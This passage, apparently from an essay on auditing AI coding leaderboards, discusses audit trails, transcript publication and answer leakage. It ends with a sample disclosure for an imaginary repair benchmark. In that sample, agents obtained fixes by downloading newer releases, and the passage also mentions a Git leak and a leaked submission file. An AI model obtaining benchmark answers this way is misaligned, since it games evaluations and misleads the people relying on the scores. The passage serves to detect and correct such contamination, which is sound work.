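In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score should come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the evaluator did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the evaluator should publish a second score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same from companies that advertise scores on private benchmarks, because outsiders can't check those scores.

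Companies disclose some problems, but often too vaguely for anyone to correct the score. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI found about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks to be broken but did not publish its label for each task. Anthropic wrote in its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that checks for memorization flagged "a subset of problems" on three SWE-bench benchmarks.

Ganhotra's list mostly concerns the benchmark, though. It would not have exposed ForgeCode's file, because that leak came from a single submission. An audit trail also needs the results of individual runs, and preferably their transcripts.

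Public transcripts have already proved useful. SWE-bench stores them for its leaderboard entries, so outsiders could look for the effects of the Git leak after it was discovered. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that those evaluators had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI's own agents had been online.

A transcript of a successful run usually contains both the task and a correct answer. Terminal-Bench asks for these transcripts. If they are public, later agents can find them in a web search and developers may collect them as training data. Deleting the answers before publication would remove much of the evidence an auditor needs. Companies may also want to keep their prompts and tools secret.

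CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, keeping the rest private, and releasing solution files only on request. Requiring people to request access slows the spread of answers but doesn't stop it, as the open copies of Humanity's Last Exam show. Evaluators can publish each task's result and audit label with much less risk, because a list of passes, failures and confirmed leaks contains no answers.

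### A model disclosure

The following disclosure is for an imaginary repair benchmark of 500 tasks, in which some agents downloaded a newer release of the project they were repairing.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Visible to the model | The issue text as it stood before the fix, the code at the base commit, earlier history and existing tests. We withheld the gold patch, later history and new tests. |
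| When we added the tests | After the agent had stopped and we had saved its patch. We ran them in a fresh container. |
| Network | The agent could reach the model's server and a public package registry. |
| Attempts | One run per task, with a limit of 50 minutes. The agent could run the existing tests freely and received no results from the hidden tests. |
| Audit method | A model that did not know the results screened all 500 transcripts. Two people then read every flagged transcript and a random 150 of the others. |
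| Audit results | The model flagged 36 runs, and the readers confirmed that the agent had obtained the fix in 30 of them (28 passes and 2 failures). They found no leaks in the 150 unflagged runs, so up to about 2% of unflagged runs may contain one. |
| Correction | We repeated all 30 affected runs once, using a copy of the registry with nothing newer than the base commit. The agent passed 17. |
| Score before correction | 350 of 500 (70.0%) |
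| Score after correction | 339 of 500 (67.8%) |
| Score with affected runs counted as failures | 322 of 500 (64.4%) |
| Published records | The result and audit label for every task in both runs, and full transcripts for 50 tasks. Other transcripts are available to auditors on request. |
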